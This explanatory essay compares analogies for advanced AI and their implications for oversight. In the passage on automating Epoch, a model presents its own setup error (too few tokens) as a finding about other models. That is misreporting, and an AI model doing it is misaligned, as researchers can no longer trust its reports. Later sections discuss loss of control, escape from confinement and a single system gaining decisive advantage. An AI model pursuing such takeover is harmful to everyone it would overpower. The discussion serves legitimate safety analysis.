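# Analogies for how advanced AI capability is organised, and what they imply for oversight

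## Models, copies, agents, oversight and takeoff

People trying to predict how very capable artificial intelligence (AI) will behave usually compare it to something familiar, such as a brilliant mind, a workforce or a company. The comparison they choose affects what they expect to go wrong, how quickly they expect AI to improve, and how they think people could control it.

In the single-mind analogy, advanced AI is one agent with one set of goals. Anyone who reasons this way will want to know what those goals are and whether people could still stop the agent.

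The population analogy compares advanced AI to a very large number of copies of one expert-level worker, as though a country had gained millions of engineers overnight. In this analogy, the number of copies matters, and so does the chance that they all share the same flaw.

The organisation analogy treats advanced AI as a firm, a market or a society, whose ability comes from how its members interact. Such a group can succeed or fail in ways that nobody could predict by studying one member.

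Each analogy picks up on something real in the way engineers build and run AI systems.

### One model, many copies

A model is a trained AI system. The models behind products such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which consist of simple processing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network makes fewer mistakes on its examples. The finished model is a very large file of numbers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison, and the developer can run copies on as many machines as it can pay for.

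A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) distinguishes the weights, which stay the same wherever they run, from an instance, which has its own live context and ends when its process ends. Stopping a copy therefore leaves the model intact, and the same weights may still be running on a thousand other machines.

A copy's context is the text it is currently working from, including its instructions, the conversation so far, files it has opened and search results. Two copies of a model have identical weights, but their contexts may have nothing in common. Running a model does not normally change its weights, so whatever one copy finds out during a task stays with that copy until a person or a program passes it on.

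A copy can also work directly only with what fits in its context window. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the consequences in AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents built on various companies' models share a group chat. After 40 actions, an agent has to stop and decide what to write into its memory file, and its next session starts from those notes. The conclusions survive, but the doubts and reasoning behind them can get lost. Even a single agent that works for weeks is more like a relay of workers passing on notes than one person with a continuous memory.

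An agent is a copy that has a goal and tools and takes many steps by itself. A chatbot answers a question and waits, whereas an agent keeps picking actions towards its goal, such as running a search or editing a file, until it judges the job finished. Ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding, carries out each action and adds the result to the agent's context before the agent picks the next one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes in its definition that an agent may delegate tasks to other agents and that it works with little or no human oversight.

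### How an agent team handles a task

An agent team, which programmers often call a "swarm", is several agents working on one project, with or without a coordinating agent. People use several agents to work faster and to deal with the limits of context. Osmani (2026) points out in *Claude Code Swarms* that models do worse as their context fills with material irrelevant to the current step, so an agent with a narrow task can do better than one with the whole project in its context.

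Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* lays out one design in detail. Anthropic is the US company that makes the Claude models, and it built this system, on a generation of Claude that it has since replaced, to answer research questions by searching the web. One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. A single agent failed at this, because it searched slowly, one step after another. The team handles such a request as follows:

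1. A lead agent reads the request, works out a plan and saves the plan to memory. Its context window holds only 200,000 tokens (word fragments), and without a saved copy the plan could drop out.
2. The lead splits the job into parts and starts other agents, typically three to five. Each gets a written brief with an objective, the form the answer should take, guidance on sources and tools, and the limits of its part.
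3. These agents work at the same time, each in its own context. Each one searches, looks at what came back, searches again, and returns a condensed answer to the lead.
4. The lead puts the answers together and decides whether anything is missing. If so, it starts more agents.
5. A separate agent goes through the draft and matches its claims to sources, and the user receives the result.

In that design the helpers never talk to one another, and the lead waits for the slowest before continuing. Osmani describes a looser arrangement in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where team members message each other directly and take their next job from a shared list. A job stays locked until the team has finished the jobs it depends on. A new team member does not inherit the lead's conversation, so the lead has to write down whatever the newcomer will need. The same basic scheme works with far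 more agents. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) had one lead and 999 helpers write a mathematical proof, using a shared database to coordinate and an automatic grader to check submitted work.

### Oversight and takeoff

Oversight is people's ability to see what AI systems do, judge it, and correct or stop it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says adequate oversight means monitoring agents in real time and overriding them where necessary, and gives several reasons why this is hard. Agents can act faster and in greater numbers than people can follow, especially when they interact with other agents. An emergency stop is little help once an agent has done something irreversible, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. Supervision also costs money and reduces the independence that makes an agent useful.

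The strictest arrangement puts a human in the loop, so that a person approves each action before the system carries it out. This is practical for one agent that asks ten questions a day but impossible for a thousand agents working around the clock, so people have to check samples, rely on summaries, or leave some of the checking to other agents. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes an engineering leader whose staff began by reviewing every decision their agents made. Later they taught the agents to refer to them only the decisions with hard trade-offs, and to batch their questions, because human attention was the scarce resource. This gives people much less to read, but they then depend on the agents to recognise which decisions are hard.

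If oversight fails completely, one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "loss of control".

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, and ends with superintelligence, which Casper and colleagues define as AI that can accomplish any cognitive work far beyond human level. For AGI, they require the ability to do "most cognitive work". They warn that other authors use these terms differently, so two people who disagree about when takeoff begins may only be using different definitions.

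The speed of takeoff matters for oversight because people need time to notice a fault, trace its cause and change how they supervise. In a fast takeoff, the next, stronger system may arrive before they have finished.

### Five questions for comparing the analogies

Adopting any of the three analogies means making assumptions about five things: how many units there are, how fast each works, how capable each is, how similar they are, and how they communicate. These are easy to conflate, which causes a good deal of confusion.

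The number of AIs in a system depends on what counts as one AI. The proof-writing run that Martin and colleagues describe had one model, 1,000 copies and one team, and each of those is a correct count. Hao and Ho list further candidates for what makes something "the same" AI, including a model's whole family of versions and the goal it pursues. On one of these readings, deleting a stored version of a model destroys the AI, while on another nothing is lost as long as some other system pursues the same goal. Anyone who wants to know how many things to switch off, or how many independent opinions a team contains, has to say which unit they mean.

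Speed is separate from ability, and companies now sell it separately. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that those models have an optional fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price. Fast mode delivers both good and bad answers sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: one that is faster than human minds, one that combines many minds, and one that thinks better. A team of fast agents can still be slow if the lead has to wait for the slowest helper.

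A single rating of each unit's ability leaves out a lot. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists a few ways agents differ from people. Agents can work for longer, take in large bodies of information at once, and draw on broader knowledge than any person has. They also make things up and exploit loopholes in how their work is scored. Calling such an agent "expert-level" doesn't specify which expert it matches or at which task.

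AI systems can be alike to different degrees. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards around biology and cybersecurity, so a user can get different behaviour from the two. Copies in an agent team may have the same weights and safeguards but different briefs. The agents in AI Village differ more deeply, since several companies trained their models.

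Communication between agents can decide the outcome even when every agent is competent. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulated settings in which several users had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Testing a single agent would not have revealed this. Designers also can't rely on one general way to improve communication, because different remedies helped in different settings. Naming a leader and stating the priorities clearly helped with a shared budget, while blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food orders.

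### When an analogy holds and when it fails

An analogy applies what people know about minds, workforces or firms to AI. Whether it works depends only on whether the two cases match in the respect its conclusion relies on, so they can differ greatly in other ways.

The workforce comparison works well for Osmani's advice on running agent teams. Two agents that edit the same file will overwrite each other's work, so each should have its own files. If jobs are too small, coordination takes up most of the effort, and if they are too large, an agent may waste hours before anyone checks its work. Managers of human programmers would recognise these problems, which come from sharing files and dividing work, and agents' lack of pay or time off doesn't change them.

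Anthropic's guide to human-agent teams takes the comparison further and treats agents much like new colleagues. Agents get defined roles, people check their early work closely, and those with a good record get more freedom. This is sensible, but a good record is evidence of future performance only if the worker stays the same. A company can replace a model overnight, changing every agent built on it at once, whereas few employers have ever had to reassess a whole department at the same time. The guide, written by Kristen Swanson, does recommend retesting tasks as models change.

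The analogy fails more clearly for interviews. An investigator who suspects wrongdoing at a firm can question ten employees separately. If they all tell the same story without having conferred, the story becomes more credible, because each employee has their own memory and judgement. Ten copies of one model may give identical answers simply because they have the same weights. The same problem affects checking. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of error one time in ten. All three will miss it one time in a thousand if their misses are independent, but one time in ten if they always miss the same cases.

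We need to measure how similar the answers of real copies are, and the evidence so far is mixed. When the lead agent in Anthropic's research system gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, two helpers duplicated each other's work on current supply chains while another studied the 2021 car-chip crisis. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Anthropic's later multiagent experiments, reports that agents built on the same base model vary little and tend to make the same key decisions. But the engineers who built the research system also saw agents take quite different paths from identical starting points.

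The value of interviewing copies separately therefore depends on the question. Copies that worked on different parts of a project have different contexts, so asking each one what it did will turn up new information, as it would with employees. But if the question is whether the overall plan is sound, they all rely on the same weights, so agreement from ten copies may provide little more evidence than agreement from one.

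## Three ways to exceed human ability, and why ability is uneven

Ten copies of a model can do about ten times as much work as one copy without being any better at judging a plan. "More capable than a human" can therefore mean several things, and Bostrom separates three of them in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014).

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagines a simulated brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem extremely slow to such a mind, so it might use a tiny body or live in a virtual world.

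A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller minds whose joint performance across many very general fields far exceeds that of any existing system. Its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better, and no single member has to be cleverer than a person.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better, so it can solve problems that people in practice can't. Bostrom explains this by comparing humans with other animals. A chimpanzee would fail at algebra even with more time. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

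*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares the three forms to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better ones. The guide also calls the collective form a little odd in this list, because speed and quality are ways of being better at thinking, whereas combining many minds looks more like a means of getting speed or quality.

Bostrom expects machines to have an advantage in all three. Electronic components switch about ten million times faster than neurons, and signals between them travel about two million times faster. This doesn't necessarily make a machine think ten million times faster than a person, since it may need far more steps to reach the same thought. A computer can also be far larger than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull. Its owners can copy and edit its software and, with some designs, merge what different copies have learned.

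### What each form can do and what it can build

Bostrom calls the tasks a system can carry out itself its direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it could do by first building something else. He argues that the three forms differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could in time create the other two. A very fast mind could spend a thousand years of its own time, perhaps a few weeks of ours, designing better minds, and it could copy itself to form a collective. A large collective could put a million members on the same design problem. A mind of superior quality could work out how to build faster hardware and then run many copies on it.

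Bostrom even puts present-day humanity in the same class, because he assumes people will eventually build a superintelligence. But he thinks any of the three forms could produce the others much sooner than people could produce the first one.

The argument assumes that long hours and large teams are enough to solve the problem of designing better minds. If solving it takes an insight that ordinary human minds can't have, at any speed or in any number, then the speed and collective forms can't produce the quality form. One reply is that a person with enough paper could in principle carry out any computation by hand, including every step of a cleverer mind's thinking. But somebody would first have to write down the steps, and there could be far too many of them even for a mind that runs a million times faster than ours. So the claim that the forms can build one another is plausible for minds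 already close to the necessary insight, but much weaker for minds far from it.

Even if Bostrom is right, what a system can do in the meantime depends on its direct reach. For example, a collective that could build a faster mind next year can't use that mind to stop an attack that will be over today.

### Ten fast workers against a thousand ordinary ones

Suppose one team has ten workers who each think and act 100 times faster than a person, and another has 1,000 workers at normal speed. The workers are equally skilled and never rest. Both teams supply 1,000 worker-hours every hour, so a manager who counts only worker-hours would pay the same for either.

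| Job | 10 workers at 100 times speed | 1,000 workers at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 one-hour steps, each of which needs the result of the one before | 10 hours | 1,000 hours, or about 42 days |
| 1,000 separate one-hour tasks | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 20 separate one-hour tasks | 72 seconds | 1 hour |
| 1,000 one-hour interviews with members of the public | 100 hours | 1 hour |

In the first job, only one person can work at a time, because each step has to wait for the previous one. This leaves 999 people idle on the large team and nine on the small team, but the small team's one active worker finishes each step in 36 seconds.

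With 1,000 separate tasks the two teams tie, which is the large team's best possible result if the work depends only on the workers. A fast worker can do the tasks of 100 ordinary workers in turn, but 100 ordinary workers can't match a fast one on a serial job. With only 20 tasks, the large team again has more people than it can use. Most real projects mix serial and separate work, and the formulas for parallel work, covered later, show how much the serial part slows the project.

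The result reverses for the interviews because interviewees talk at normal speed. The same is true of a chemical reaction or a court hearing if a worker has to attend throughout. Ten fast workers could catch up only if each held 100 conversations at once and switched between them, which software can often do but a person can't.

*Superintelligence 5* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A collective needs work that it can divide, usually has to communicate more, and can't produce any single result as quickly as a fast individual. This suggests that a comparable fast mind can do at least as well at everything. The guide raises a possible exception, that a group may contain people with different knowledge and approaches, and answers that a single fast system could try different approaches one after another. This answer works only if the system can approach a problem in different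 ways, which a single model may not be able to do, whether it runs as ten copies or as one copy ten times as fast.

The guide also gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at once finish when the luckiest of them finds it, which may be only slightly sooner than one person would. Splitting the job among agents did work well for the test question about company boards that Anthropic gave its research system, because looking up one company's board doesn't require knowing another's.

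### Kasparov against the World

Assuming equal skill makes the arithmetic easy but ignores differences in quality. A chess game hosted online by Microsoft in 1999 is a well-known attempt to pit numbers against quality. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played White against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The World had a day for each move and played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had put more effort into it than into any other game.

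Tens of thousands of weaker players did not add up to one better player. A vote selects the most popular move, so if most voters overlook the best move, adding voters who are prone to the same mistake won't help. If there are only two candidate moves and each of 1,001 voters independently has a 60% chance of picking the right one, the majority will almost certainly be right. If each voter has a 40% chance, the majority will almost certainly be wrong. Adding voters makes the result more certain in both cases, but improves it only when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

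The World lost, but it played much better than its typical member would have alone. It kept the game close for a long time, which hardly any of the voters could have managed against Kasparov.

It's hard to say how much of that gain came from the number of players. The World had four strong young players as official advisers, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, did much to organise its analysis. Members also used chess programs and argued about moves on a public forum, which Kasparov could read. Near the end of the game, Krush's advice arrived too late for one important vote. Another way of combining the members' ideas, such as letting a few strong players choose among them, might have worked better or worse than voting. This was also only one game, and a draw would have suggested a quite different lesson.

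Chess also suits the individual unusually well. Each side makes one move at a time, so 50,000 players can't divide the game among themselves. If Kasparov had instead played 50,000 separate games against them, with a day for each round of moves, he would have had less than two seconds per move.

The history of science is a larger but less clear test of number against quality. In the discussion below the reading-group guide, one commenter reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. The commenter blamed organisation, because a field can only read and absorb so much. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that many physicists could do the first experiments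 but each later one was much harder. Both explanations fit the decline, so we can't tell from the figures how much a larger number of equally able minds would add if someone organised them well.

### Whether "human level" is a point on a scale

Bostrom's three forms all take the human mind as the starting point. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, and he rejects the common picture of ability as a ladder with a mouse near the bottom, a person higher up and AI climbing past. A pocket calculator is far better than any human at multiplication but can do little else. To place it on a ladder, we would have to decide how much multiplication counts compared with everything the calculator can't do, and people will reasonably disagree about that.

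The choice also affects how today's leading models rank against each other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a general index of ability and separate versions for particular fields. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index on its release, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable's 167.

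The reply to Kelly is that these differences are small compared with what the models have in common. A model that does well on one benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) usually does well on others, and new models tend to improve on most of them at once. If ability had many unrelated dimensions, we would expect both patterns to be much weaker.

Epoch's index relies on this pattern. It uses item response theory, as the reference page *Epoch AI* explains, a method that comes from the design of exams. In its basic form the method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and predicts the model's score as

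score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. To take invented numbers, if D is 160 and a is 0.2, then models with capabilities of 155, 160 and 165 should score 27%, 50% and 73%. A computer adjusts all the values together until the predictions fit the known scores as well as possible. Two models can then be compared even if they have never taken the same test, provided that other models connect the tests they did take.

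One number per model can predict much about its benchmark scores only because those scores rise together, and it doesn't capture everything. Epoch AI (2025) discussed a second factor behind the scores, which it called "Claudiness" because Claude models had so much of it. Claude models were better at acting as agents than their general ability would suggest, and worse at mathematics and interpreting images.

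There is good evidence for a common factor in AI models' abilities, but it doesn't establish that there is a human level. Part of the correlation comes from time, since newer models are better at nearly everything. Children's height and vocabulary also rise together because both increase with age, though they are separate traits. More importantly, the common factor describes how AI models differ from one another, so their strengths may still be nothing like a person's.

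Suppose, for illustration, that models are 40 points above human experts in mathematics and 40 points below them in judgement, and that they gain ten points in both every year. The two scores rise at the same rate, but the models are never at human level in both at once. When they match people in judgement after four years, they are 80 points ahead in mathematics. On this picture, an AI that has only just met the human standard in every field is already far beyond it in some, and "human level" is a long period during which AI passes people in one skill after another.

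### Uneven results in 2026

Some of the most demanding tests now leave little room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's scores as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. But even a single model's ability can depend on its harness (another name for scaffolding). Fortune (2026) reported that Astra got its near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 result with a particularly powerful harness. With the benchmark's standard harness, it scored 63%.

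Epoch got very different results when it gave models its own staff's work. In the first round, in October, its researchers tried six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a rubric listing what an employee's work would have to get right, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely leave the task to AI. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

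*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why 65% is still a failure. The models may be meeting the easier items, and somebody has to find and repair the rest. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needs judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. When the researchers asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic in Epoch's style and gave it plenty of examples, it included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

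A model can have a good average score and still complete hardly any tasks without errors. If a task has ten items that must all be right, and a model gets each one right 65% of the time, it will get all ten right about 1% of the time. At 82% per item, this rises to about 14%, and at 95%, to 60%. Real items aren't independent, so these numbers are only a guide. But they suggest that scores could rise for some time while people still have to fix almost everything, and that many tasks could then become automatic fairly quickly.

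Newer models did not change the verdict in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level at the top of Epoch's general index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor in analysing a data centre, so whether they were "at human level" on that task depends on whether Epoch compares them with contractors or employees.

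The result "none on any task" is less damning than it sounds. The researchers had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If researchers drop a task whenever AI masters it, the remaining tasks will always be ones AI can't yet do. The study also covers only one small organisation, whose staff set the tasks and know exactly how they like them done.

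The Remote Labor Index, another test of paid work, gives a similar result. It measures how often human judges rate an AI's work on a freelance project as at least as good as a professional's. According to The Decoder, it covers 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent at the index's launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which has since had several successors. That is about six times the launch rate, but judges still rated the AI's work as worse than the professional's on about five projects in six.

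By contrast, Epoch AI notes in an essay that an earlier model, GPT-5.2, had already matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many occupations. The same generation of models could be at human level or far below it, depending on which set of jobs a researcher chose.

OpenAI's figures on its own research staff, published in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), show how uneven agents can be even within one workplace. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in 25% when they wrote code for running finished models and serving them to users. A research engineer might do both of these technical jobs in the same week.

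Agents' success depends on the length of a task as well as its type. In October, agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not be due only to better agents. The comparison between monitoring and serving code has the same problem. If researchers give agents only routine monitoring but try them on difficult serving code, the agents' ability differs less between the two than their success rates suggest. The measurements are also somewhat uncertain because an AI classifier judged the outcomes in OpenAI's September study.

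A model's weak domains aren't always the ones people expect. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, probably the field AI companies have worked on hardest.

### Uneven ability and the comparison with human workers

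People's abilities are uneven too, and a brilliant surgeon may be a terrible manager. But we know from experience which human abilities usually go together, and we rely on that knowledge constantly. An employer assumes that a job applicant who has published good experiments will notice when a fifth of their runs return nothing. That assumption is nearly always safe for a person, but Astra's pilot experiment shows that it isn't safe for a model. We can therefore infer less about a model's other abilities from an impressive result than we could about a person's from the same result.

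The remaining gaps are also getting harder to see. The business professor Ethan Mollick calls the newest Claude model "Jagged AGI", meaning it is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes how the model worked out how to turn a small USB keyboard into a games console at the first attempt, without public instructions. Mollick then asked it to recreate the poet W. H. Auden's famously difficult 1941 literature course and make it fun. It first built an accurate but joyless website with 15 weeks of tests, and then a children's game with bells. It didn't notice any of the problems itself, but it could fix each one within minutes once Mollick pointed it out. He can't always tell whether the model's taste or his own instructions were at fault.

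Because ability is uneven, it is risky in the population analogy to count copies as if they were staff. OpenAI calculated in September that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This was not equivalent to quadrupling its staff, because high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and in the preceding six months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. More copies of the same model would add a lot of capacity where the model is strong and much less where it is weak. OpenAI expects that as agents take over the work they do well, the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

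The organisation analogy fits uneven ability better, because firms exist partly to combine people with different strengths. A team could give its mathematics to Astra and its programming to Claude. This works when the models have different weaknesses and somebody knows what they are. It doesn't help with a weakness that all the leading models share, and Epoch found that all six fell short of its staff's standard. The idea that human intelligence depends on society raises further questions about this analogy, which belong in the discussion of firms and markets.

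Because a model's abilities are uneven, success or failure at one task doesn't establish what else it can do. People who picture a single mind may overlook this. They may assume that a model able to prove a difficult theorem could also run a company or carry out a secret plan over several years, or that a model which misreads its own experiment can't be dangerous. To replace an employee, a model has to be good enough at nearly every part of the job, so its weakest abilities matter most. But it may need only one very strong ability to do serious harm. An agent that can reliably break into computers is dangerous even if it can't design a readable chart.

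## Advanced AI as a single mind

The single-mind analogy goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he predicted a machine with vast artificial neural circuitry, which people would probably build in their own image. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

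The same reasoning would work for a laboratory full of machines, but Good pictured a single machine. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that suits something with a will of its own.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted this passage and thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing part, which is that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. To show why confinement would fail, Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and so has about a year to plan for every half minute that passes for them. Vinge was also open to forms other than a single machine. He thought large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, and that a strongly superhuman intelligence would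 probably be a society of competent parts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), became the best-known advocate of a more specific story. As the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes summarises it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a small team builds a "brain in a box in a basement", which improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this in a debate about the speed of takeoff.

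Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, described a similar "seed AI" but left open whether the transition would be abrupt and singular or gradual, with several competing powers. The 2014 book develops the case in which one system gains a decisive strategic advantage, so that nobody can stop it from doing as it pleases. It could then form a singleton, which the book defines as a world order with "only one effective agency" at the highest level of decision-making. That agency could be a single mind, but it could also be a world government or a million AIs that always acted together.

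### Byrnes's brain-like system

Byrnes defends much of the basement story, but for different reasons than Yudkowsky. He doesn't think large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will ever become superintelligent. He expects somebody to discover a different learning algorithm that works roughly like the human brain.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. Yet people have used this one design, unmodified, to develop farming, science and rockets. They can learn to steer a new kind of remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, without anyone redesigning their brains. Byrnes infers that general intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers haven't found yet.

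If he is right, the remaining work could be very small:

- Training a human-level system might need only about one gaming graphics chip, and a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.
- Getting from a system that seems irrelevant to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. Byrnes contrasts this with the *AI 2027* scenario, which assumes millions.
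- The same step might take at most two years on the calendar, and possibly no time at all if a single training run covers it.

Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to build one, so watching the big data centres would help regulators very little. The developers might also reach superintelligence before releasing any product. In that case, the new system would enter a world much like today's, with no comparable AIs to compete with or restrain it.

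However, Byrnes compares the single agent he imagines to a million fast, "telepathic" clones of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for the speed of his thinking. The clones count as one agent because of how they relate to one another.

A commenter on the post objected that weaker versions of the new algorithm would come first. These would need far more computing power, so they would probably appear at large companies, which would combine them with language models. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, similarly argues that the leading companies already own enough hardware to scale up a new approach quickly. Both objections challenge the idea of a small team more than the idea of a single mind, because a large company could also build a single dominant system. But several systems may arrive together if several companies adopt the idea at about the same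 time.

Byrnes replies that adding intermediate stages won't prevent one system from dominating. Whether there are three steps to superintelligence or five, he expects at least one to be large enough for the new system to overpower all earlier ones. This depends on the size of each step compared with the leader's head start. If rivals take the same step a month later, and a month is too short for the leader to disable them, no system will dominate.

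Events since 2025 have somewhat challenged Byrnes's view of language models. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, he stopped calling their future a "plateau", because chess engines also keep getting better at chess. He admitted he was somewhat surprised by how powerful they had become, but still expected them to struggle in areas that no human had covered. In *Foom & Doom 1* he had predicted that language models would never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Epoch's trials of models on its own staff's work suggest that they are still some way from doing this.

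### From coherent goals to one agent

Someone who expects a million copies to behave as one agent is relying on three claims:

1. A very capable system will pursue goals coherently.
2. Its parts or copies will share those goals.
3. People can therefore predict its behaviour best by treating it as one agent.

A system pursues a goal coherently if it keeps choosing actions that lead to the same outcome, even when circumstances change. The best reason to expect advanced AI to do this is that ambitious projects require it. An AI that works around every obstacle to building a factory will get it built, while one that abandons the project halfway won't. Developers also want systems that finish tasks, so they train for that. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes takes seriously the worry that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results, will favour systems that pursue reward by any means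 available.

Another, more formal argument starts with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. If it has A, it will pay to swap to C, then to B, then back to A, ending up with what it started with and $3 poorer. Agents that don't want to waste resources should avoid such circular preferences, and an agent without them or similar inconsistencies behaves as though it were maximising a single score.

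Byrnes thinks this argument assumes its conclusion. The circle is a waste only if the agent cares only about where it ends up. Someone who pays for a guided walk that ends where it began hasn't made a mistake, because they wanted the walk. Similarly, a superintelligence could care about how it acts as well as about the results, and might refuse to lie even when lying would work.

This objection defeats the claim that a very capable system must care only about outcomes, but it doesn't show that the system would be safe. Von Neumann, like everyone, had many preferences about how to behave, and Byrnes is still confident that a million fast copies of him could permanently prevent anyone from building a rival. A few stable long-term goals would be enough to lead the copies to do this.

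*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) makes a different objection, that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in several senses. A system that is only good at planning might keep one absurd goal forever, but we have no reason to assume it could also do science or manipulate people. A system with every human ability could do those things, but it could also reflect on its goals and change them. A commenter replied that plenty of brilliant, reflective people have kept terrible goals. That is a fair point, and an AI that did revise its goals could pursue the new ones just as coherently.

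Advanced AIs may share goals because they can be copied. If a model's goals are in its weights, all its copies start with the same goals, whereas a company's employees differ in character. Bostrom notes in a 2009 essay that each new copy also starts with everything its predecessors learned, and Byrnes expects copies to merge what they learn afterwards.

Two agents can be rivals even when their goals sound identical, as when two heirs both want the throne. Copies of an AI that all want a disease cured share a goal, but if each copy wants to keep itself running, they are competing for the same computers.

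Byrnes expects brain-like AI to change its weights constantly as it learns, so that "it becomes a different AI as you run it". A million copies that spent ten years of their own time on different subjects would become a million somewhat different AIs, unless they merged often enough to cancel out the differences. It is therefore safer to assume that copies share goals in today's models, whose weights normally stay fixed, than in the system Byrnes is worried about.

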